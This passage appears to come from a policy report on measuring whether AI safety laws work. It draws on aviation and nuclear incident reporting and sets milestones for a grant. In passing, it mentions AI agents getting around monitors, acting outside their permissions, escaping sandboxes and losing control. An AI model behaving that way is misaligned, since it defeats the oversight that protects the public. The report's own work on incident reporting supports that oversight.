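The people who classify incidents can also change the count. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth facility deliberately recorded air traffic controllers' errors as pilots' errors or non-events. In 2011 reported errors barely rose, to 1,895, but senior FAA officials had decided that 157 events at Charlotte's airport, all involving one disabled aircraft near a runway, were not incidents. Including those events would have made the increase 9%.

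To make investigations more independent, the FAA moved them from individual facilities to three regional offices. That was a sensible response to what had happened at Dallas, but it left only 16 people to do work that at least 300 had shared part-time. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities the auditors visited worried that the regional offices lacked the staff or local knowledge to investigate properly.

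The FAA also adopted a new measure, the number of high-risk events per 1,000 cases of aircraft flying too close together. Its goal was no more than 20, and the 2011 figure was 24.5. But finding more minor cases lowers this figure. If there are 25 high-risk events among 1,000 cases and better software finds another 500 minor cases, the rate falls to about 17 and the agency meets its goal, although there are just as many high-risk events as before. Dividing the number of high-risk events by the number of flights avoids this.

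Even a rate per flight can be ambiguous when reporting practices change. GAO found that the rate of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, rose from 11 to 18 per million operations between 2004 and 2010. It attributed the increase partly to new reporting rules but thought incursions might also have become more common.

### Near-miss reports and surveys

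The FAA also funds a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe anything they think made a flight less safe. NASA removes their names, and those who report within ten days get limited immunity from penalties. The FAA warns that the reports are generally unsuitable for measuring trends, because reporting is voluntary and nobody checks most of the accounts. It recommends using them to find hazards and early signs of accidents.

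The number of reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656. NASA (2021) attributes the fall to the drop in flights during the pandemic. Without that explanation, the fall might have looked like a large improvement in safety.

An AI regulator could get the same kind of benefit from a similar system. One engineer's account of how an agent got around a monitor might help every developer, even if nobody knows how common the problem is. But a funder shouldn't set a target for the number of such reports, because that would encourage people to file trivial reports if the goal is more, or withhold reports if the goal is fewer.

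Another way to estimate a rate is to ask a random sample of people what they have seen. NASA tried this with a large survey of pilots, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. The National Academies reviewed the project and concluded that sample surveys can produce statistically valid rates and trends for events such as bird strikes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) found that NASA had designed its survey appropriately but that sampling and other problems complicated the analysis.

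A survey of staff at AI companies could ask how often, in the past three months, they had seen an agent act outside its permissions. The answers wouldn't depend on how a statute defines an incident or whether a lawyer decides to report one. Two engineers might describe the same event, so to avoid counting it twice, the survey would need to ask about dates and projects without identifying anyone, which is difficult in a small team. An independent body would probably get franker answers than a regulator.

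### A nuclear plant whose indicators gave no warning

Nuclear regulation shows what can happen when indicators are sound but too narrow. Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has collected performance indicators from every commercial reactor each quarter and colour-coded each result, from green to red. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's use. A plant with more than three leaves the green range and usually gets extra inspections.

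Operating hours measure how much a reactor is used, but plant operators feared that if the commission counted shutdowns that staff triggered by hand, staff might hesitate to stop a reactor when they should. The commission continued to count these shutdowns. AI regulators would face the same problem if they treated every paused test as a failure, because the law should encourage developers to stop a test when an agent behaves strangely.

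In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. The plant's performance indicators had been green. They measured things like shutdowns and the availability of safety equipment, and none measured corrosion on the lid.

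Besides its indicators, the commission had inspectors at the plant, but they also missed the importance of the signs. It later gave more attention to safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety ahead of production. It proposed a fine of $5.45 million in April 2005, three years after the discovery, so a funder who judged the regulator by its penalties in 2003 would not yet have seen this fine.

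A frontier developer could file every report on time, pass the usual tests and still have a weakness that no indicator covers. Some inspections should therefore let experts look wherever they suspect a problem.

### Data that exist or are due

California will produce the first official incident data under a US frontier AI law. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary is due on 1 January 2027 and annually after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary goes to the legislature and, under the act, to the governor.

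It can include only anonymised and aggregated information, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public won't learn which models were involved. The original reports are exempt from California's public records law. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a total by type of incident could reveal which company was responsible, so the office may publish very little.

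The first total could also be zero, since the state decided that the July attack did not meet the reporting threshold. A zero could mean that companies were safe, that the definition was too narrow, that incidents went undetected, or that companies illegally failed to report them. Legislators could learn more by asking how many incidents companies reported informally to the office and how many the office judged not to qualify.

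The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Since the summary covers only reviewed incidents, the published total could fall in a busy year if the office reviews fewer public reports. The form also has no question about how much a company had used or tested the model, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it. Adding a question about hours of agent use would create little extra work for companies.

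The office may later designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, and developers may then follow that standard instead, even if it doesn't require them to tell the state. If several companies switched, California's count of reported incidents could fall sharply without any change in the number of actual incidents.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements. Both laws take effect in January 2027. Three states will provide more data than one, but adding their totals could count a single incident three times, and anonymous summaries would make the duplicates hard to find. The states could avoid this by giving each incident a shared reference number.

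The most informative figure so far is the number of losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's investigators. Institutes' tests, companies' system cards and voluntary disclosures add useful detail, but they don't cover the same companies or period, and no one has combined them into a reliable rate.

### SB 53, the EU AI Act and CAISI in December 2026

The table applies the eight indicators to two laws and one agency. For the EU, it covers only the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. "None known" means no public record of a case exists.

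| Indicator | SB 53 | EU AI Act | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff in post | Unknown | Mixed: 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | Poor: about $15 million, and some staff have left |
| Rules in force | Good: since January 2026 | Good: enforceable since August 2026 | Not applicable: its agreements are voluntary |
| Information requests and audits | Mixed: subpoenas to OpenAI, but no required audits | Good: formal requests since August 2026 | Good: over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
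| Penalties | None known | None known | Not applicable: no power to fine |
| Incident reports | Number unknown; the July attack fell outside the duty | Number unknown | Not applicable: no reporting duty |
| Releases delayed or changed after outside testing | None known | None known | Unknown; OpenAI credits earlier joint work with insights into two vulnerabilities |
| Safeguards checked by outsiders | Poor: the act doesn't require it | Unknown: the AI Office can do it | Mixed: CAISI tests models but has recently published little about American ones |
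| Rate of serious incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

All the good results are for rules and official activity. Neither law has a confirmed success on the three indicators closest to the danger. CAISI may have a partial success in the vulnerabilities OpenAI mentioned, though OpenAI's statement doesn't show how much safer its models became. Funders can reasonably say that the two laws have taken effect, but there isn't yet evidence that either has reduced risk.

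SB 53's mixed score for information requests is generous. California's attorney general used subpoenas, but the lawsuit that followed relies on older laws, and he could probably have investigated without SB 53. The subpoenas therefore do poorly on the test of sensitivity to the policy. A penalty for breaking a published framework would do much better, because California could not have imposed one before 2026.

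Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with a set of principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Its main criticism was that the act requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, while the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It concluded that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because of its mandatory audits, limits on releases and dedicated regulatory board.

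That comparison is fair to the two texts, but it doesn't measure results. SB 1047's audits might have been shallow, and its board might have had too few staff. SB 53's defenders can also say that it is meant to gather evidence for later laws. By that standard, the best test in 2027 is whether the incident reports give legislators information that companies had not already made public, and whether legislators use it. LawAI notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

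Nobody has properly measured the rate of serious incidents, and doing so would take new data and a common definition. But the EU's AI Office and CAISI probably already have unpublished information about companies' safeguards. Either could quickly improve the public evidence by reporting how many models it had tested, how many serious flaws it had found and how many of those flaws the companies had fixed, without naming a company or describing an attack.

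### Staged milestones for one grant

A hypothetical funder is considering a $2 million grant to a campaign for a state law like the hypothetical one described earlier, with a ten-day deadline for reporting incidents. The law would cover five developers, take effect six months after it is signed, and create an office with ten staff.

Before the campaign starts, the funder and the campaign group write down what they will check and what would count as failure. If they waited until the law had passed, both would be tempted to check only what had gone well.

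| When | What to check | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whether the final text would cover at least four of five real incidents from 2026; whether the office has a budget and can inspect companies' logs | The text covers fewer than three, or the office has no budget or no power to inspect |
| One year later | Whether the duty is in force, at least seven of the ten staff are in post, and the office has asked companies how they detect incidents | Legislators have postponed the duty, or fewer than four staff are in post |
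| Three years later | Whether companies reported at least 80% of the qualifying incidents that inspectors find in their logs; whether a report has led to a documented change in a safeguard or release | Companies reported less than half, or nobody can document a single change |

When the bill is signed, the funder can give the final text and the five incidents, which should include the attack on Hugging Face, to a lawyer who did not work on the campaign. A law that copied SB 53's definition would probably fail this check, since that definition did not cover the Hugging Face attack or the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The check would take a few days and would reveal SB 53's most serious weakness before anyone announced a victory.

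The one-year check mostly measures capacity, because six months of reports is too little to judge by. A low number of reports at this stage doesn't show success or failure. The evaluator can learn more from a drill, in which the office describes an invented incident to each developer and asks who would decide whether to report it, and how quickly. If two of the five developers can't answer, the office knows to start with them. The drill can't replace an inspection, because a developer could prepare for it and still ignore real incidents.

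After three years, inspectors review a random sample of test logs at each developer. If they find 20 qualifying incidents and companies had reported 16 of them, the reporting rate is 80%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The funder should treat a result between 50% and 80% as inconclusive and pay for a larger sample. The inspectors should also record how serious the unreported incidents were, since a company that reported 15 trivial escapes and hid one attack would have a reporting rate of 94%.

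A documented change in a developer's practices matters as much as the reporting rate. For example, a developer might add a monitor after the office circulates a warning, or postpone a release until it has repaired a sandbox. Because the developer might have made the change anyway, the evaluator should ask for records from the time and the view of someone outside the company. If the law does well on both indicators, the funder still won't know how far the risk of a catastrophe has fallen, but it will have evidence for almost every earlier step in the probability chain.

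The funder holds back 40% of the grant for work after passage.

| Part of the $2 million grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Campaign up to signature | $1,200,000 |
| Record of companies' practices before the law takes effect | $150,000 |
| Legal and technical advice on the detailed rules, and defence of the law | $250,000 |
| Independent evaluation at one and three years | $200,000 |
| Reserve for repairing the law | $200,000 |

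The record of earlier practices has to come first, because nobody can reconstruct it reliably three years later. Researchers would collect each developer's published commitments, interview current and former staff, and list every known incident. The evaluator should not belong to the campaign group, which has an interest in the result, and the contract should let the evaluator publish unfavorable findings.

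The state should pay for the office, preferably through fees on large developers, as New York plans to do. A philanthropic funder could pay officials' salaries for a few months to speed up hiring, but this would give companies grounds to question the office's independence. Developers pay for their own logging and reporting. If the legislature refuses to fund the office, the funder should count that as a failure at signature rather than quietly cover the gap.

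How the funder spends the reserve depends on where the law fails. If the definition misses important incidents, the funder pays for a campaign to amend it. If the office can't hire, the funder pays for a campaign to increase its budget. Other groups can apply alongside the original one, because a group that always received more money after a failure would have less reason to get the text right the first time. If Congress has displaced the law and there is no realistic chance of restoring it, the funder keeps the $200,000.
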